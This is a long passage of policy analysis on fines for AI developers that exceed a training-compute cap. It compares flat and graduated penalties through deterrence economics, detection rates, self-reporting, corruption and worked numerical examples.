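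Even if fines were perfectly predictable, the legal maximum would still limit them. Suppose everyone knew that the Commission would fine the developer in the worked example $60 million for a twofold overrun and the maximum of $600 million for a hundredfold one. With an even chance of detection, moving to the larger run would add $270 million to the expected penalty and $1.7 billion to the gain. Under the state laws, the penalty for a first violation can range only from nothing to $1 million, however serious the violation.

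Other EU laws have higher ceilings. According to Christoph, the maximum fine is 4% of turnover under the EU's data protection law and 6% under the Digital Services Act. With a 6% ceiling, a graded fine in the worked example could keep pace with the gain up to a fourfold overrun instead of a twofold one.

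## Detection that improves with the size of the run

The worked example gives every overrun the same even chance of a fine. This understates how well flat fines deter large overruns, because a hundredfold overrun needs far more chips, electricity or time than a twofold one and should be easier to detect. If larger overruns are more likely to lead to a fine, the expected penalty rises with the size of the overrun even if the fine is flat. This is the strongest objection to the premise that the expected penalty stops rising beyond some size of overrun.

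Suppose the fine for any overrun is still $600 million, but the chance of paying it rises from 20% just above the cap to 100% at a hundred times the cap. These rates are invented. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

| Overrun | Chance of a fine | Expected penalty | Gain | Net result | Net result at even odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 times the cap | 20% | 120 | 41 | −79 | −259 |
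| 2 times | 40% | 240 | 301 | +61 | +1 |
| 10 times | 80% | 480 | 1,000 | +520 | +700 |
| 100 times | 100% | 600 | 2,000 | +1,400 | +1,700 |

The flat fine now provides some marginal deterrence, since the expected penalty for a hundredfold overrun is five times that for the smallest. But the gain is almost fifty times as large, so the hundredfold overrun is still the best choice. Going from a tenfold to a hundredfold overrun adds $120 million to the expected penalty and $1 billion to the gain. Better detection can't close this gap, because the chance of a fine for the hundredfold overrun is already 100% and the expected penalty can never exceed the fine.

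Detection that rises with the size of the run reduces the maximum fine a legislature needs. At these rates, a flat fine of $2 billion would leave no overrun in the table profitable, compared with $4 billion if the odds of detection were even. A racing developer, which gains an extra fixed sum from any breach, is harder to restrain. It would prefer the hundredfold overrun to the slightest one until the flat fine reached about $2.45 billion.

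For some companies, the reply succeeds completely. Suppose a company has a turnover of $100 billion, much of it from other business, and would gain the same amounts from an overrun as the developer in the example. Its maximum fine, at 3% of turnover, is $3 billion. With a 50% chance of detection, a hundredfold overrun would still earn it $500 million after the expected penalty. If the chance of detection rises with the size of the run, the four expected penalties are $600 million, $1.2 billion, $2.4 billion and $3 billion, and every overrun loses money. A flat fine is enough in this case, provided that detection does rise this steeply.

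Catching more small overruns can weaken marginal deterrence under a flat fine. If regulators raised the detection rate for twofold overruns from 40% to 90%, the expected penalty would rise to $540 million, which would make overruns of that size unprofitable. But the gap between the expected penalties for twofold and hundredfold overruns would shrink from $360 million to $60 million. A developer determined to break the cap would have less reason to stop at twofold.

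### General and specific enforcement

Whether a regulator needs graded fines depends partly on how it looks for offenders. Shavell (1989), in *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law*, distinguishes general enforcement, which can catch people for any of a range of harmful acts, from specific enforcement, which targets one type of act. A police patrol is general enforcement because it may come across a thief or a vandal.

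Shavell finds that if all enforcement is specific, then under broad assumptions every act should carry the most extreme sanction. The authorities can raise the fine for a minor act to the maximum and search for that act less often, which keeps the expected penalty the same and saves money. They can't do this under general enforcement, because fewer patrols would also catch fewer serious offenders, whose fines are already at the maximum and can't be raised to compensate. Patrols frequent enough to deter serious acts also catch minor offenders, so the fines for minor acts can be lower. The best sanctions under general enforcement therefore start low, rise with the harm and reach the extreme only for the worst acts.

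For example, suppose a regulator wants an expected penalty of $60 million for a twofold overrun and $300 million for a hundredfold one. If its inspections catch half of all overruns regardless of size, it needs fines of $120 million and $600 million. If it can search for each size separately, it can set both fines at $600 million and catch 10% of twofold overruns and half of hundredfold ones. Developers who care only about average outcomes face the same incentives either way.

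Shavell (1989), in *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts*, considers offenders who choose which harmful act to commit. When enforcement is general, so that every act carries the same chance of arrest, marginal deterrence may require sanctions to rise more steeply with harm than they would if each person could commit only one kind of act. When enforcement is specific to each act, the best sanctions are the same for every act.

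A flat fine for breaking a compute cap could therefore be sensible if the regulator could control the chance of detection at each size of overrun. In practice, enforcement would probably be mixed. An audit of all of a developer's computing records would be general, because it might find an overrun of any size, while a register of the largest computing clusters would mainly help to find the largest runs.

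*Monitoring vis-a-vis Investigation in Enforcement of Law* (Mookherjee and Png, 1992) also recommends a mixture of penalties. In its model, regulators can adjust investigation, but not monitoring, to the severity of an offence. They have to monitor when people don't report some offences adequately or when investigation is too expensive. They should then rely on monitoring and graduated fines for small offences, without investigating them. For large offences, they should set the maximum fine and vary how often they investigate.

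Under a compute cap, monitoring could mean routine checks of developers' records, and investigation could mean opening a case after signs of a large run. In the worked example, a regulator using the maximum fine of $600 million would have to catch 50% of twofold overruns, about 80% of threefold overruns, and all overruns just below fourfold to cancel the gain from the overrun. Varying the rate of investigation can therefore replace a graded fine only up to that point.

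Regulators can also vary what happens after detection. In their 1994 paper, Mookherjee and Png assume that the authorities monitor every level of an activity at the same rate but can prosecute and punish different levels at different rates. As acts become more harmful, the expected penalty may need to rise faster or more slowly than the harm, depending on how the cost of monitoring compares with the cost of prosecution and punishment. A regulator that finds small and large overruns equally often can still make the expected penalty rise with the size of the overrun by prosecuting more of the large ones, but only until it prosecutes all of them.

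### What makes a large run visible

The physical size of large training runs gives some support to the assumption that they are easier to detect. Suppose a run lasts 90 days and each chip sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second, about 40% of the rated speed of an Nvidia H100, and needs 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. The table shows what a developer would need under a cap of 10^25 FLOP.

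| Size of run | Chips | Power |
|---|---|---|
| At the cap | 3,200 | 4.5 megawatts |
| 1.1 times the cap | 3,500 | 5 megawatts |
| 2 times | 6,400 | 9 megawatts |
| 10 times | 32,000 | 45 megawatts |
| 100 times | 320,000 | 450 megawatts |

A site drawing 450 megawatts uses as much electricity as a fairly large power station produces, so its suppliers and the local grid operator will know about it. But a site that can train at 1.1 times the cap looks almost the same as one that trains lawfully.

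A developer can train for longer instead of using more chips, but only to a limited extent. The 3,200 chips that reach the cap in 90 days would need 180 days to reach twice the cap, about two and a half years to reach ten times the cap and almost 25 years to reach a hundred times. No developer trying to beat a rival could wait years. Erben and colleagues report that training compute has grown since 2018 through larger numbers of chips, longer training and better hardware, and that the number of chips now contributes most.

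However, regulators who can see a data centre can't necessarily see what its chips are doing. A company may own 320,000 chips to serve customers and train many lawful models. Over 90 days, a twofold overrun would occupy only 2% of them, while a hundredfold overrun would occupy them all. The chance of detection may therefore depend on the overrun's size relative to the company's total computing capacity. The companies with the most chips could have the best chance of hiding a moderate overrun, even though regulators know where their data centres are.

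To find undeclared runs, Erben and colleagues suggest that regulators keep a database of large clusters and their owners. Cloud providers could also be required to identify customers who rent more than a certain amount of compute, as banks do to prevent money laundering. These measures would work better for larger runs, but whistleblowing might not. An employee has to know about a run and consider it serious enough to report, and a slight overrun may look like an accounting dispute.

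Test scores can provide another clue, because a model that performs unusually well for its declared compute may have used more. This helps only if outsiders can test the model. If a developer trained a model with a hundred times the threshold compute and kept it for its own research, outsiders would have no scores to check, even though such a model might be the most dangerous of all.

Erben and colleagues doubt that comprehensive verification is feasible without new laws or international agreements. They are unsure whether the EU AI Act authorises regulators to obtain cloud providers' data, and they expect some providers to resist in order to protect their clients' secrets. No compute cap appears to be in force, so there is no enforcement record from which to estimate how detection rises with the size of a run. The increase from 20% to 100% in the example is plausible if inspectors have access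 to data centres and their records, but optimistic otherwise.

### Measuring the overrun

A flat fine requires the regulator to prove only that a run exceeded the cap. A graded fine also requires the regulator to measure the excess, which can be much harder.

The number of chips and the length of a run set an upper limit on the compute a developer could have used. The 32,000 chips in the tenfold example would have delivered about 25 times the permitted compute in 90 days if they had run constantly at their full rated speed. They would have delivered ten times the permitted amount at 40% of that speed, and less if they had stood idle for part of the time. An inspector who knows only the chip count and duration can therefore rule out a hundredfold overrun but can't tell a tenfold one from a twentyfold one.

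Records of how fully the developer used the chips narrow the range. Erben and colleagues would ask developers to submit these records along with the training time, the number and type of chips and the basic design of the model. They would also require two estimates of the total, one based on the hardware and one based on the model's parameters. A large difference between them could reveal a false declaration. For a standard language model, the second estimate is roughly six operations per parameter for each word or word fragment in the training data. A model with 100 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion words and fragments would have used about 9 × 10^24 FLOP, just below the cap. If the hardware-based estimate were 4 × 10^25 FLOP, the developer would have to explain the difference.

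There is still no standard method for measuring training compute across different kinds of model. Test scores are an even less precise measure of compute, because better algorithms can produce the same scores with less of it. A lawful developer with unusually good algorithms could therefore appear to have exceeded the cap. Estimates of how quickly algorithms improve are so uncertain that a court would have good reason to reject test scores as proof of a particular overrun, though the scores are more useful as grounds for an inspection.

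Inspectors with access to hardware and records should be able to distinguish a twofold overrun from a hundredfold one, but perhaps not an eightfold overrun from a tenfold one. Without either kind of access, they may know only that a breach occurred, and graded fines then work badly. Suppose the fine is $200 million for a twofold overrun and $600 million for a hundredfold one, and a regulator that can't prove the size must impose the smaller fine. If it can prove the size of only half the hundredfold runs it detects, the average fine for them falls to $400 million. This halves the difference between the fines for the two overruns and gives developers a reason to keep poor records.

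### The reward for concealment

Developers can try to avoid a penalty by splitting their compute between runs or declaring less than they used. How much they gain by doing so depends partly on the penalty schedule.

Under a flat fine of $600 million, reducing the chance of a fine by 10 percentage points saves a developer $60 million on average, whatever the size of the overrun. Once the breach has been detected, the developer saves nothing by understating its size. Under the graded fine of $2 billion per tenfold step, with no ceiling, the same reduction saves $200 million for a tenfold overrun and $400 million for a hundredfold one. A developer could also cut its fine from $4 billion to $2 billion by passing off a hundredfold overrun as a tenfold one.

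The developers with the largest overruns would therefore have the most reason to hide them, which could cancel some of the natural increase in detection. In the example, a tenfold overrun with an 80% chance of detection carries an expected penalty of $1.6 billion. A hundredfold overrun brings another $1 billion in gains, so deterring the larger run requires an expected penalty of at least $2.6 billion, which means a 65% chance of detection if the fine is $4 billion. Concealment would have to reduce the chance of detection from 100% to below 65% before the developer preferred the larger run. Any money spent on concealment would also reduce the developer's profit from the breach, although it would benefit no one else.

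A separate penalty for lying can remove the advantage of understating a run's size. Suppose regulators have detected a hundredfold run, and the developer has a 40% chance of convincing them that it was only tenfold. The lie saves $2 billion if it succeeds, or $800 million on average. An additional fine of at least $1.33 billion for a failed lie would cancel that saving, since the developer has a 60% chance of paying it. The penalty ceiling would have to be high enough to allow this fine on top of the one for the overrun.

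### Lower fines for developers who report themselves

Regulators can avoid some of the cost of detection by persuading offenders to come forward. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, show how to do this without weakening deterrence. An offender who cares only about average outcomes will report a breach if the fine for doing so is no more than the expected penalty for staying silent:

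r ≤ ps

Here r is the fine for a reported breach, s is the fine for an unreported one and p is the chance of catching it. Setting r equal to ps, or very slightly lower, encourages offenders to report without making the offence more attractive. The authorities no longer have to investigate those who report. Offenders who dislike risk also benefit, because they pay a known fine instead of risking a larger one.

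With the flat $600 million fine and rising detection, the fines for reported overruns would be $120 million, $240 million, $480 million and $600 million. Fines would then be graduated for developers who report, even though the fine for staying silent was flat. The discount for reporting falls from 80% for the smallest overrun to zero for the hundredfold one, because a developer who is certain to be caught needs no discount to report.

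A uniform discount would have much worse effects. Suppose every developer that reported paid half the usual fine, or $300 million. Those with overruns of 1.1 or 2 times the cap would not report, because their expected penalties are only $120 million and $240 million. Those with tenfold and hundredfold overruns would report and pay $300 million each. The discount would halve the expected penalty for the hundredfold overrun and remove the $120 million difference between it and the tenfold one.

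Developers might also confess to a small overrun to hide a large one. Kaplow and Shavell's solution is to audit people who report smaller offences more often, and those who report no offence most often of all. They set the chance of an audit at

pᵢ = (R − rᵢ) / (S − rᵢ)

where rᵢ is the fine for the offence reported, R is the highest fine for any reported offence and S is the most that someone caught lying can pay in total. The table applies this formula to an invented set of fines with S at $600 million.

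| What the developer reports | Fine for a truthful report | Chance of an audit |
|---|---|---|
| No overrun | None | 75% |
| Twofold | $100 million | 70% |
| Tenfold | $300 million | 50% |
| Hundredfold | $450 million | None |

A developer that has a hundredfold overrun but reports a tenfold one pays $300 million immediately and has a 50% chance of paying another $300 million. It pays $450 million on average, the same as if it had told the truth. The other two lies also cost $450 million on average, so the developer gains nothing by lying. Kaplow and Shavell state that their results still hold when people can choose among several harmful acts, though the best level of each fine changes.

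The penalty ceiling is a problem here too. If the fine for reporting a hundredfold overrun were $600 million, the same as the maximum for lying, the regulator would have to audit every developer that reported a smaller overrun or none. If the fines for reported overruns stayed at the levels in the table and the maximum for lying rose to $6 billion, the regulator would need to audit only 7.5% of developers that reported no overrun.

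Self-reporting saves less when regulators rely on monitoring. Kaplow and Shavell point out that if some drivers told the police in advance that they planned to speed, the police would still need almost as many officers at the roadside to catch the others. Similarly, a regulator would have to maintain a register of large clusters even if several developers confessed. It would save on the audits and investigations it no longer had to carry out. An early report might also reduce the harm, as it does after a toxic spill, because officials could secure or test a model before anyone released it.

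Some developers would still stay silent. Kaplow and Shavell note that offenders may underestimate the penalty, fail to realise that they have broken the law or know that the authorities are unlikely to catch them. A discount based on the average chance of detection won't attract a developer that has hidden its run unusually well.

Requiring developers to delete illegal models could discourage reports even more. Suppose a developer with a twofold overrun must give up the model if it reports, losing its whole $301 million gain. If it stays silent, it has a 20% chance of losing that gain and paying the $600 million fine, for an average loss of about $180 million. It would stay silent even if reporting carried no fine. At the 40% detection rate in the example, the average loss from staying silent would be about $360 million, and the developer would report if the fine for doing so were below about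 $60 million.

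## The case for the maximum penalty on every breach

A legislature could impose the maximum penalty for every breach of a compute cap, however slight. That would be the better policy if the maximum kept nearly every developer within the cap, or if a twofold overrun were about as dangerous as a hundredfold one. The case for graduated penalties depends on both conditions being false.

### Becker's argument

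The economic case for maximum penalties comes from Becker, in *Crime and Punishment*, the 1968 article to which Stigler was responding. Becker adds up what offences cost society:

loss = D(O) + C(p, O) + b × p × F × O

O is the number of offences, and D is the harm they do minus what offenders gain. C is the cost of catching and convicting offenders, p is the chance of conviction and F is the punishment. b converts the offender's punishment into a loss to society. It is about zero for a fine, because somebody else receives the money, and above one for prison, because taxpayers also pay for the guards.

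Suppose offenders care only about average outcomes, and the state halves the probability of punishment, p, while doubling the penalty, F. The expected penalty stays the same, and so do the number of offences, the harm and the cost of punishment. The cost of enforcement, C, falls because the state needs fewer police and courts. The state can repeat this until p is close to zero and F is enormous. For the developer in the worked example, a 50% chance of a $600 million fine is equivalent to a 25% chance of a $1.2 billion fine, or a 1% chance of a $30 billion fine, which is more than its annual turnover.

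The same reasoning applies to small offences, so every offence ends up with the largest punishment available. Wilde (1992), in *Criminal choice, nonmonetary sanctions and marginal deterrence*, calls this a conundrum that has plagued the economics of crime. Even a very costly punishment seems to cost society nothing if it deters everyone, because the state never has to use it.

Becker didn't think the argument always held. If offenders enjoy risk, a rare but severe punishment deters them less than a frequent, milder one, and the best policy combines a moderate chance of conviction with a moderate punishment. He thought this fitted the evidence on serious crime in the United States, where the chance of conviction seemed to matter more than the sentence. He also warned that judges and juries may refuse to convict when punishments are very high. He argued that both the chance of conviction and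 the punishment should rise with the harm an offence does, as they did across seven American felonies.

An AI company may act as if it liked risk even if its managers don't, because it can't lose more than it owns. A 10% chance of a $10 billion fine and a 50% chance of a $2 billion fine both have an expected cost of $1 billion. But a company with $2 billion in assets would lose only $200 million on average in the first case, compared with $1 billion in the second. Raising the fine can therefore make up for a lower chance of punishment, as Becker proposed, only until the fine reaches what the offender can pay.

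Even where the argument works, it leaves some offenders undeterred. Polinsky and Shavell (2008) explain in their survey *law, public enforcement of* that a state using the maximum fine should catch so few offenders that the expected fine is below the harm, because the last bit of deterrence isn't worth the enforcement expense. A regulator following this advice would accept that some developers will exceed the cap. If it fined every overrun the same amount, it would have little influence over how far those developers went.

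Raising the maximum penalty may not reduce breaches. In the model in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024), the chance of monitoring needed to deter someone is the benefit of the offence divided by the penalty, so doubling the penalty halves the monitoring required. Under two of the paper's monitoring policies, the enforcer responds by monitoring less and offences don't fall, though they do fall under the best long-run policy. A legislature that doubled the maximum fine for exceeding a compute cap might therefore get cheaper enforcement but no fewer breaches, unless it also protected the inspection budget.

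### Three developers under one ceiling

If large overruns already draw the maximum fine, a legislature can punish them more than small ones only by lowering the fine for small ones. Polinsky and Shavell warn that the lower fine may not deter people who would have obeyed the law under the higher one.

Suppose two developers can exceed the cap twofold or tenfold, while a third, developer C, has only enough chips for a twofold overrun. The chance of a fine is 50%. The law at first fines every overrun the maximum of $600 million, then cuts the fine for a twofold overrun to $100 million, which lowers the expected penalty for that overrun from $300 million to $50 million. The table shows net results in millions of dollars.

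| Developer | Gain per tenfold increase | Twofold, flat fine | Tenfold, flat fine | Choice | Twofold, graded fine | Tenfold, graded fine | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | +1 | +700 | Tenfold | +251 | +700 | Tenfold |
| B | 310 | −207 | +10 | Tenfold | +43 | +10 | Twofold |
| C | 500 | −149 | Not possible | No breach | +101 | Not possible | Twofold |

Graduated penalties reduce B's overrun from tenfold to twofold, as their supporters intend. But they don't restrain A, and they give C an incentive to break a cap that it obeyed because of the flat fine.

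A lower fine for the small breach redirects a developer only if the extra gain from the larger run is below the extra expected penalty:

g(10) − g(2) < p × [F(10) − F(2)]

The right side is $250 million for every developer. The extra gain is $217 million for B and $699 million for A. The test doesn't apply to C because it can't choose the larger run. C compares only the gain from a twofold overrun with the expected penalty for it.

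Few developers are in B's position. Among those with enough chips for either run, graduated fines redirect only the ones that gain between $300 million and $358 million per tenfold increase in compute. Developers that gain more than this behave like A. A flat fine already kept those that gain less within the cap, but the graduated fine makes a twofold overrun profitable for any of them that gain more than $166 million.

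A moderate cut to the fine for a twofold overrun can be worse than a deep one, because it can make breaching profitable for C without leading B to choose the smaller overrun. If the legislature cut the fine only to $200 million, C would gain $51 million by breaching, but B would still choose the tenfold overrun because it would lose $7 million on the twofold one. B would change its choice only if the fine fell below about $167 million.

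More general models have the same drawback, including the one in which Mookherjee and Png recommend light penalties for minor acts and none for the most trivial. Bond and Hagerty (2009) point out in *Preventing crime waves* that under this policy some people typically commit harmful acts that the state could deter cheaply. The state accepts those acts to keep a gap between their penalties and the penalties for worse ones. Making trivial overruns legal would also, in effect, raise the compute cap slightly, apart from any allowance for accidents.

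Wilde shows that economic theory doesn't guarantee a rising schedule, because his model, in its most general form, doesn't imply that more harmful crimes should carry heavier sanctions. Some special cases do, but he leaves readers to decide whether they are reasonable. The result also requires different crimes to share the cost of enforcement, as when one inspection could uncover an overrun of any size. This uncertainty remains despite economists' work on the subject. Raskolnikov, in *Six Degrees of Graduation*, thinks they understand penalties that vary with the size of an offence better than those that vary with the offender's culpability or record. Whether graduation helps depends on how many developers resemble A, B and C, which a legislature would have to estimate.

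### When several developers breach at once

The example keeps the chance of a fine at 50% however many developers break the cap. In practice, a regulator has a limited number of investigators and can't quickly train more. Bond and Hagerty examine this problem in a model with two potential offenders and enough staff to investigate only one. The authorities have imperfect information about what each has done and investigate whichever looks worse.

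Suppose both developers have B's gains, $93 million from a twofold overrun and $310 million from a tenfold one. If only one commits a tenfold breach, it has a 90% chance of investigation and an expected penalty of $540 million, so each will obey the cap if it expects the other to. But if both commit tenfold breaches, each has only a 50% chance of investigation, and its gain exceeds its expected penalty by $10 million. The same flat fine can therefore produce either full compliance or two tenfold breaches, depending on what each developer expects of the other. Bond and Hagerty call the second outcome a crime wave.

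Now suppose the legislature halves the fine for a twofold overrun to $300 million. A developer with a twofold overrun has a 20% chance of being investigated if its rival has a tenfold overrun, and a 50% chance if its rival's overrun is also twofold. A developer with a tenfold overrun has an 80% chance if its rival's overrun is twofold. These probabilities are invented. The table shows one developer's net results in millions of dollars.

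| Developer's choice | Rival at tenfold, flat fine | Rival at tenfold, lower twofold fine | Rival at twofold, lower twofold fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obey the cap | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Twofold | −27 | +33 | −57 |
| Tenfold | +10 | +10 | −170 |

With the lower fine, a developer whose rival is at tenfold does better by dropping to twofold. Once its rival is also at twofold, it does better still by obeying the cap, so both developers end up complying. A twofold fine of $300 million is enough to restore compliance here. When the chance of a fine was fixed at 50%, the legislature had to cut the twofold fine below $167 million to change B's choice at all.

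Bond and Hagerty prove that in a crime wave, lowering the penalty for the moderate offence has no effect at first and then always reduces crime. They don't recommend lowering it to zero, because a large enough cut leads to new moderate offences.

Graduated penalties often backfire when offenders normally expect each other to obey the law. Suppose each developer would gain $520 million from a tenfold overrun and $157 million from a twofold one. Under the flat fine, neither would breach alone, because the expected penalty for a tenfold overrun is $540 million. Now suppose the fine for a twofold overrun falls to $200 million and a lone one has a 65% chance of being investigated. The expected penalty is then $130 million, less than the $157 million gain, so each developer has a reason to break the cap. Bond and Hagerty find that graduation initially increases crime in this situation whenever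 the authorities' information is poor enough.

A compute cap could plausibly produce crime waves. When one developer breaches the cap, investigators have less time for the others, and its rivals may fear falling behind if they keep complying. The second effect isn't in the model, but it would make a wave more likely. But only a few companies can afford very large runs, and a well-funded regulator might be able to investigate them all. The case for graduated penalties is therefore stronger when an agency has too few staff, as the EU's AI Office may, than when it can examine every suspicious run.

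More staff may not solve the problem completely. Bond and Hagerty show that, even without a crime wave, adding investigators can make both severe crime and full compliance more likely. Better information about whom to investigate reduces crime more reliably. For a compute regulator, that might mean paying for accurate records of large clusters before hiring more investigators.

### Officials who can be bribed

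Graduated penalties also require honest officials. In *Norm Flexibility and Private Initiative*, Immordino, Pagano and Polo (2005) study a company that can continue with a lawful activity or invest in research with uncertain effects, such as developing genetically modified seeds. If the research succeeds but its results prove harmful, the company chooses how harmful a product to sell. When officials are honest, the best law allows the widest possible range of fines, to give the company a reason to choose a less harmful product.

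In their model, lowering the smallest fine doesn't lead more companies to break the law, because the most profitable harmful product is always worth more than the maximum fine. Any company that discovers how to make it will break the law anyway. The model leaves out developers like C, which obey only because the fine for a small breach is high.

When officials are corrupt, Immordino and colleagues recommend a single maximum fine. Suppose the fines are $100 million for a twofold overrun and $600 million for a tenfold one, and an official can report either figure. The official threatens to report a tenfold overrun unless the developer pays a bribe of $250 million, half the difference between the fines. The developer pays the bribe and the $100 million fine, so a breach costs it $350 million whatever its real size, and the penalty gives it no reason to choose the smaller overrun. A flat fine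 removes this opportunity for extortion because the size of the overrun no longer affects what the developer owes.

However, officials in the model can't deny that any harm occurred. A real official could take a bribe to report that a developer had obeyed the cap, and under a flat $600 million fine even the smallest offender would pay a lot for that report. Bribery may also be less of a threat when only a handful of companies are large enough to be worth investigating and several people check each case. Under a treaty, national loyalty could have the same effect as a bribe. A government that wanted to protect its leading AI company might report a tenfold overrun as twofold, so graduated penalties would need inspectors whom the other members trusted.

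### How quickly danger rises above the cap

Whether it is worth causing more small breaches to prevent large ones depends on how steeply danger rises with the size of the overrun, which can't be inferred from the link between compute and capability.

The three-developer example gives a rough standard for when graduation reduces total harm. Suppose many developers have enough chips for either a twofold or a tenfold overrun, and their gains are spread evenly over the relevant range. Graduation would then create about 2.3 new twofold breaches for every developer it moved down from tenfold, so it would reduce total harm only if a tenfold overrun did more than 3.3 times as much harm as a twofold one. A tenfold overrun is also worth 3.3 times as much to a developer, so graduation helps if harm rises faster than the gain. Each additional developer like C, which has enough chips only for the small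 breach, raises the ratio of harms required.

The next table sets the harm of a twofold overrun at 1 and shows how many new twofold breaches would cancel the benefit of moving one developer from a tenfold overrun to a twofold one. The size of the step in the third row is invented.

| How harm rises | Harm at tenfold | New twofold breaches that cancel the benefit |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to compute above the cap | 9 | 8 |
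| By the same amount per tenfold increase | 3.3 | 2.3 |
| One large step at fivefold | 20 | 19 |
| Catastrophic just above the cap, then level | 1 | 0 |

The best penalty can jump even when harm rises smoothly. *How Optimal Penalties Change with the Amount of Harm* (Rasmusen, 1995) gives an example in which the best penalty jumps from 3.20 to 21.91 when the harm of a crime rises from 15 to 16. A small penalty deters casual offenders, but only a very high one deters serious offenders, so a moderate penalty deters few more people than a small one. Raising the penalty also makes each wrongful conviction worse. The state should therefore keep the penalty low until the harm justifies deterring serious offenders too, then raise it sharply.

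Ordinary and racing developers might form two such groups. Rasmusen's argument would then support a light penalty for the least harmful overruns and a much heavier one for the rest. If even the smallest overrun were harmful enough to justify deterring racing developers, the heavy penalty would apply to every overrun. Rasmusen analyzes each crime separately, but he expects that accounting for marginal deterrence would make the penalty schedule steeper without removing its jumps.

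If harm rises in steps, penalties need to rise only where harm does. If the only step is at a fivefold overrun, fining a tenfold overrun more than a twofold one is very valuable, but fining a hundredfold overrun more than a tenfold one achieves nothing. If the step is at twentyfold instead, getting a developer to cut its overrun from tenfold to twofold wouldn't reduce harm. Nobody can say with confidence where such steps are, and better algorithms would move them to lower amounts of compute over time. A legislature that guessed wrong could weaken the fine for small breaches without reducing harm from larger ones.

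If catastrophe becomes likely just above the cap and further compute adds no danger, the maximum penalty should apply to every breach. Lighter penalties for small breaches would help nobody by moving B to a smaller overrun, and they could be disastrous if they tempted C to breach.

But the risk of catastrophe can grow with the size of the run. Suppose a twofold overrun has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and a tenfold overrun has a 4% chance. Moving one developer from a tenfold to a twofold overrun would reduce the risk by three percentage points, enough to offset roughly three new twofold breaches. Maximum and graduated penalties both leave some chance of disaster, so calling that outcome unacceptable doesn't settle which policy is better.

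If such a disaster did $100 billion of damage, few companies could pay for it afterwards. Polinsky and Shavell note that the law can punish a dangerous act before it causes harm, with a fine based on the expected harm. That fine would be $1 billion for the twofold overrun and $4 billion for the tenfold one, before any increase to account for developers who escape detection. Under a $600 million ceiling, a regulator trying to match fines to danger would therefore impose the maximum for both overruns, even though the tenfold one was four times as dangerous.

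The danger just above a cap also depends on where the legislature sets the cap. Developers have already gone far beyond 10^25 FLOP, the limit in the Sanders and Casar bill, so it is hard to argue that catastrophe begins just above that level with today's methods. A cap there is easier to defend as a safety margin. A twofold overrun would then use up part of the margin, and a hundredfold overrun might go well beyond it. If the cap were instead set near the largest runs anyone has tried, nobody would have comparable experience with runs above it, so a steep rise in danger just past the cap would be harder to rule out.

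### The bright line and its critics

A bright line is a clear limit, and any breach of it is serious, however small. Its defenders can accept that larger overruns are more dangerous and still want the maximum penalty for even the smallest one.

One reason for the maximum penalty is that developers can treat a low fine as a business expense. Under the graded schedule, a developer planning a twofold overrun expects to pay $50 million, which it could budget for along with chips and electricity. A small breach may also be worth more than it seems, because on Ho and colleagues' estimate of algorithmic progress, a twofold overrun puts a developer four to five months ahead of a lawful rival. If several companies paid for that lead, those still obeying the cap would have a reason to exceed it too or to demand a higher limit, and the effective cap could become twice the legal one.

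A bright line may be especially valuable in an international agreement. Governments that have given up an advantage need to know whether others have done the same, and it is easier to agree that a run exceeded the cap than to agree on by how much. If a member could exceed the cap twofold and face only a light penalty, the others might start preparing to do so too.

Critics of a bright line can reply that a heavy penalty for a slight breach makes regulators' mistakes expensive. Suppose regulators examine half of all developers and wrongly find a small overrun in 5% of the lawful runs they examine. A $600 million fine would cost a lawful developer $15 million on average, compared with $2.5 million if the fine for a small overrun were $100 million. To avoid that risk, some developers would stay far below the cap and give up training that the law allows. Block and Sidak, in *The Cost of Antitrust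 Deterrence*, similarly oppose enormous, rarely enforced penalties for price fixing because prosecutors and judges sometimes mistake healthy competition for collusion.

Such mistakes also weaken the deterrent. If regulators also clear 5% of the guilty developers they examine, the expected penalty is $285 million for a breach and $15 million for a lawful run. Obeying the cap therefore saves the developer $270 million, instead of the $300 million it would save if regulators never erred. A rare but ruinous fine also burdens risk-averse companies more than its average cost suggests, which is one of Polinsky and Shavell's reasons for keeping fines below the maximum.

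Officials may also refuse to impose the maximum for a trivial breach. Friedman writes in *Making Sense of English Law Enforcement in the Eighteenth Century* that, with only slight exaggeration, English courts early in that century either hanged convicted felons or let them go. A regulator that had to choose between a $600 million fine and no fine for a 3% overrun might often choose no fine. If developers came to expect this, a small breach could cost them less under the bright line than under a graduated schedule of modest fines that officials were willing to impose.

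Heavier penalties can also encourage offenders to shift the blame. Gauriot and Wisniewska (2026), in *Sanctions, Evasion, and Deterrence*, studied a large increase in speeding penalties in Queensland, Australia. Higher fines alone reduced reoffending only slightly, while higher fines combined with more demerit points reduced it by 4.6 percentage points. But the additional points also led more drivers to say someone else had been driving. Similarly, an AI company that would have paid a smaller fine for a small overrun might respond to the maximum fine by attributing the run to a subsidiary or a customer.

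These objections are strongest for small or accidental overruns, while the case for a bright line is strongest for deliberate ones. Part of the disagreement also comes from the ceiling on fines. If the legislature kept the $600 million fine for a twofold overrun and raised the fine for a tenfold one to $2 billion, B and C would both obey the cap. A would break even on the tenfold run and gain only $1 million from the twofold one. The law could then discourage the larger breach without reducing the fine for the smaller one, provided A could pay the $2 billion.

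## How to build a schedule that rises with the overrun

A law can raise fines for large overruns without lowering them for small ones only if its highest fines are very high and developers can pay them. How high those fines must be depends on the formula that turns an overrun into a fine. In the worked example, each tenfold increase in compute is worth $1 billion to the developer, and half of all overruns lead to a fine.

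### Four forms of schedule

The simplest formula charges a fixed amount for each cap's worth of excess compute, so a twofold overrun is charged for one unit and a tenfold overrun for nine. The first units are worth the most to the developer. Just above the cap, its gain grows by $1 billion divided by the natural logarithm of 10, or about $434 million, per cap's worth. With even odds of a fine, the charge has to be twice that, about $869 million, to make the slightest overruns unprofitable. Later units are worth less but carry the same charge, so the fine reaches $7.8 billion for a tenfold overrun and $86 billion for a hundredfold one, when $2 billion and $4 billion would have cancelled the developer's gains.

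A charge per tenfold overrun avoids this excess because it rises in the same way as the gain:

fine = C × log₁₀(x)

Any value of C above $2 billion deters every overrun in the example. Setting C at $2.1 billion leaves a small margin, and the penalty is then $2.1 billion for a tenfold overrun and $4.2 billion for a hundredfold one.

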